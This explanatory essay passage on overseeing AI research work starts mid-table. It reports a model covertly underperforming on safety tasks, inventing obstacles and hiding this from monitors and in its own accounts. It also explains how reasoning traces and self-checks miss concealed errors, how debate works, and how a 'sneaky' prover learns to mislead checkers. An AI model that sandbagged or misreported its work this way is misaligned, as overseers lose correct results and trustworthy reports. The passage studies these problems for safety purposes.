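| Formal statement read by itself | Busnello | Wrong or empty definitions | Differences from the paper |
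| Link between the two machine models | Toledo, with Claude agents and Lean | A mismatch in how time is counted | Steps still in prose |
| New proofs | O'Donnell, Mazor and Pass, and others | A false conclusion | Errors in the first argument |

Readers also worked out what the result changes, which checking the proof could not show. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithm does not contradict. Under that hypothesis, many of the old conclusions survive almost unchanged. For example, an algorithm that decides in 2^(n^0.99) steps whether three colours are enough for a network of n points would still contradict the 1990 hypothesis.

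Some authors now plan these layers from the start. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents from two companies found the proofs, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The human author checked the main formal definitions and statements. The author's limited time therefore goes to the part that Lean can't check, which works because those statements are far shorter than the proofs.

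### A model that did worse work without saying so

Nobody has suggested that the models in the ETH case had a reason to misstate the theorem. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a model, GPT-6 Astra, whose poor work followed a pattern that ordinary mistakes don't explain. Staff had noticed it dropping working solutions and making up obstacles while it helped with safety research.

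To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed practically no difference.

Because the tasks match, a general lack of skill can't explain the gap. Random slips can't either, since they would be equally common under both descriptions. The comparison is therefore much more informative than a score of 10% on safety tasks alone, which would have suggested only that the tasks were hard.

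The same figures show why the behaviour is hard to spot in daily use. Out of 100 items, the model would fail about 84 under the capabilities description and 90 under the safety description. If the safety description only turned successes into failures, it caused about six of the 90 failures, or one in 15. Someone who examined a single failure would usually be right to call it ordinary. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the model's own account of its work did not reveal it.

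The gap was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The association doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, but it suggests that a self-check would be a weak remedy, because a copy of the model that reads the same description could have the same doubts. A check might work better if the copy saw only the code and the specification, without the purpose of the work, or if the earlier model that showed no gap did the checking. Both ideas are inferred from the results and would need testing, and the code sometimes makes the purpose obvious anyway.

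OpenAI also says that for many of these tasks, such as training models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The developer loses the model's help either way, but after an open refusal a person knows the work is missing and can answer the objection or give the task to someone else. If the model covertly does poor work, the result looks like an honest attempt, and other researchers may conclude from it that a safety method doesn't work.

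### Judging research when there is no answer key

The matched comparison depended on graded items, but much of the work that people would like to hand to models, such as choosing which research to pursue, has no such grading. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) built a test of this choice called *TASTE*. For each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, the model has to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

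With 92 pairs, chance moves a score by several points. The standard error of a 50% score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval around a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from random guessing, but clearly below the human estimate.

Newer models did not do better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, a score would have to fall below about 40% to be unlikely by chance. Models of this generation prove famous conjectures, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain their weakness here. Models can get exact feedback on proofs and programs during training, but the value of a research proposal may take years to appear.

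The experts' labels are opinions, and the human figure of 77% shows that experts also disagree with one another. A model could in principle be right where the experts are wrong, but an operator can't recognise those cases and so can't treat a model's disagreement with experts as a sign of good judgement.

*TASTE* also measures how models judge other people's proposals, which is probably easier than judging their own. Its scores can't distinguish a model with poor judgement from one that withholds its real assessment of safety research, because both could give identical answers. Telling them apart would require a matched set of proposals on another subject, as in OpenAI's coding experiment.

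### Visible reasoning as evidence

A reasoning trace can show what a verdict leaves out. If a model writes that it doubts the purpose of a task and then hands in weak work, a reader can connect the weak work to the doubt. A trace that records a fault is strong evidence of that fault. The value of a clean trace depends on how often traces record the faults that occur.

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs contain a concealed error. The trace reveals it in 60% of those cases, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. After a clean trace, the chance of a concealed error is

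(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 2.1%

If the trace revealed only 20% of concealed errors, the chance of a concealed error after a clean trace would be 4.1%, hardly lower than the original 5%. Reading the trace would take as much time as before but provide little reassurance when it was clean.

Recent evidence suggests that traces are becoming less revealing. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's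 training. If that continues, developers will lose some of the evidence that traces provide by building better models.

Methods for shortening reasoning add to the problem because they deliberately remove text to save money. Traces are still useful, though, and the institute also concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### The case for cheap checks

Unlike human review, self-checks can be run on everything a model produces, and the shortest add only a few tokens. Even a check that misses half of all errors can find more of them than careful people who see a small sample.

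If the 100 harmful errors in the earlier example are spread over 10,000 outputs, one self-check finds 51 of them. Human reviewers who have time to read 200 outputs, chosen at random, and who catch 90% of the errors in them will find about two. Most harmful errors in ordinary work may well be honest ones, and for those the self-check is far better than random human review.

This argument counts all errors together, but the result is different for concealed ones. The self-check finds none of the ten, while random reading finds an average of 0.18, or about one in every six batches of this size. Even at that low rate, the company can learn over time that the problem exists and roughly how common it is.

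Using the self-check to decide which outputs people read creates a problem. Suppose the check also raises a false alarm on 1% of the good outputs. The reviewers then have 99 false alarms and 51 real ones to read, and they have time for all 150. If they read only those outputs, they will never see a concealed error, because by assumption the check never flags one. If they used their remaining 50 readings on a random sample, they would find a concealed error about once in 22 batches. The company needs this sample to learn about the errors the check misses, however efficiently the check finds the rest.

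A self-check also helps before anyone reviews the work. Anthropic reports that its models often write parts of a proof in Lean while they look for the argument, and appear to use the results to tell whether they are on the right track. Lean checks whether those parts are valid, though the model chooses which parts to submit. Routine self-checks are most valuable when they produce outside evidence like this, such as when a model runs a test or looks up a document instead of rereading its own work.

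If a developer also trains on the verdicts, the model can learn to produce answers it will approve without becoming more accurate, as the training experiments showed.

### Setting copies of a model against each other

Two copies of a model have the same knowledge but can have different goals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two copies take turns arguing for different answers. A judge picks the more convincing copy, and training rewards only the winner. Each copy then gains from exposing the other's errors, including errors that a model working alone might have had reason to hide.

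Debate can also make checking much easier. Suppose the copies disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, too many for the judge to add up. The copy with the wrong total must give a subtotal for each half. If the two subtotals add up to its total, at least one of them is wrong, and its opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal to split in the next round. After ten rounds only one number remains, and the judge checks it against the list.

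Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe the general advantage. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has short evidence that is quick to check. If both sides of a debate argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

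An early debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple network that saw only six pixels of each image, and two players who could see the whole image took turns choosing them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the players could reveal only real pixels, while a debater who uses words can make false statements.

This matters because a long argument can contain an error that neither side can find, as Barnes and Christiano (2020) later described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge a faulty step. This can't happen in the example with 1,024 numbers, because each copy can check every subtotal.

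Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate between language models with a weaker model as the judge. Debate helped the judge more than a single adviser randomly assigned to defend the right or wrong answer. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters and judge had the same information, the results were mixed.

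These findings concern copies arguing opposing sides. In the self-correction experiments, discussion among copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than a plain vote, but those copies had no opposed rewards, so that result isn't evidence against debate as Irving and colleagues describe it.

Opposed rewards address concealment most directly, but they don't remove a blind spot that both copies share. If neither copy knows that a step is wrong, neither can point it out, and the judge will see an honest debate that reaches a wrong conclusion. The reward for exposing errors also works only if the judge recognises valid criticism. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety tasks suggests that two copies may also both hold back if they object to a task's purpose, even though the rules give each a reason to expose the other. It is unclear whether training for debate would overcome such a shared tendency.

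Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used opposed rewards in another way. They trained models on school mathematics problems with known answers, in repeated rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
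4. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, so it has to learn to see through the sneaky ones.

As training continued, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure also became better at judging them, although they had taken no part in the training. Rewarding only correct answers made people worse at judging solutions and could make the solutions harder to follow.

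This training is useful for oversight because it makes a person's check easier instead of replacing it. But people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training produced a model that was better at misleading them. A developer has to be sure whether it is using the helpful prover or the sneaky one. The method also relies on an answer key to decide which solutions earn the helpful reward and which earn the sneaky one. For a research proposal or a long argument in words, somebody would first have to decide what counts as correct.
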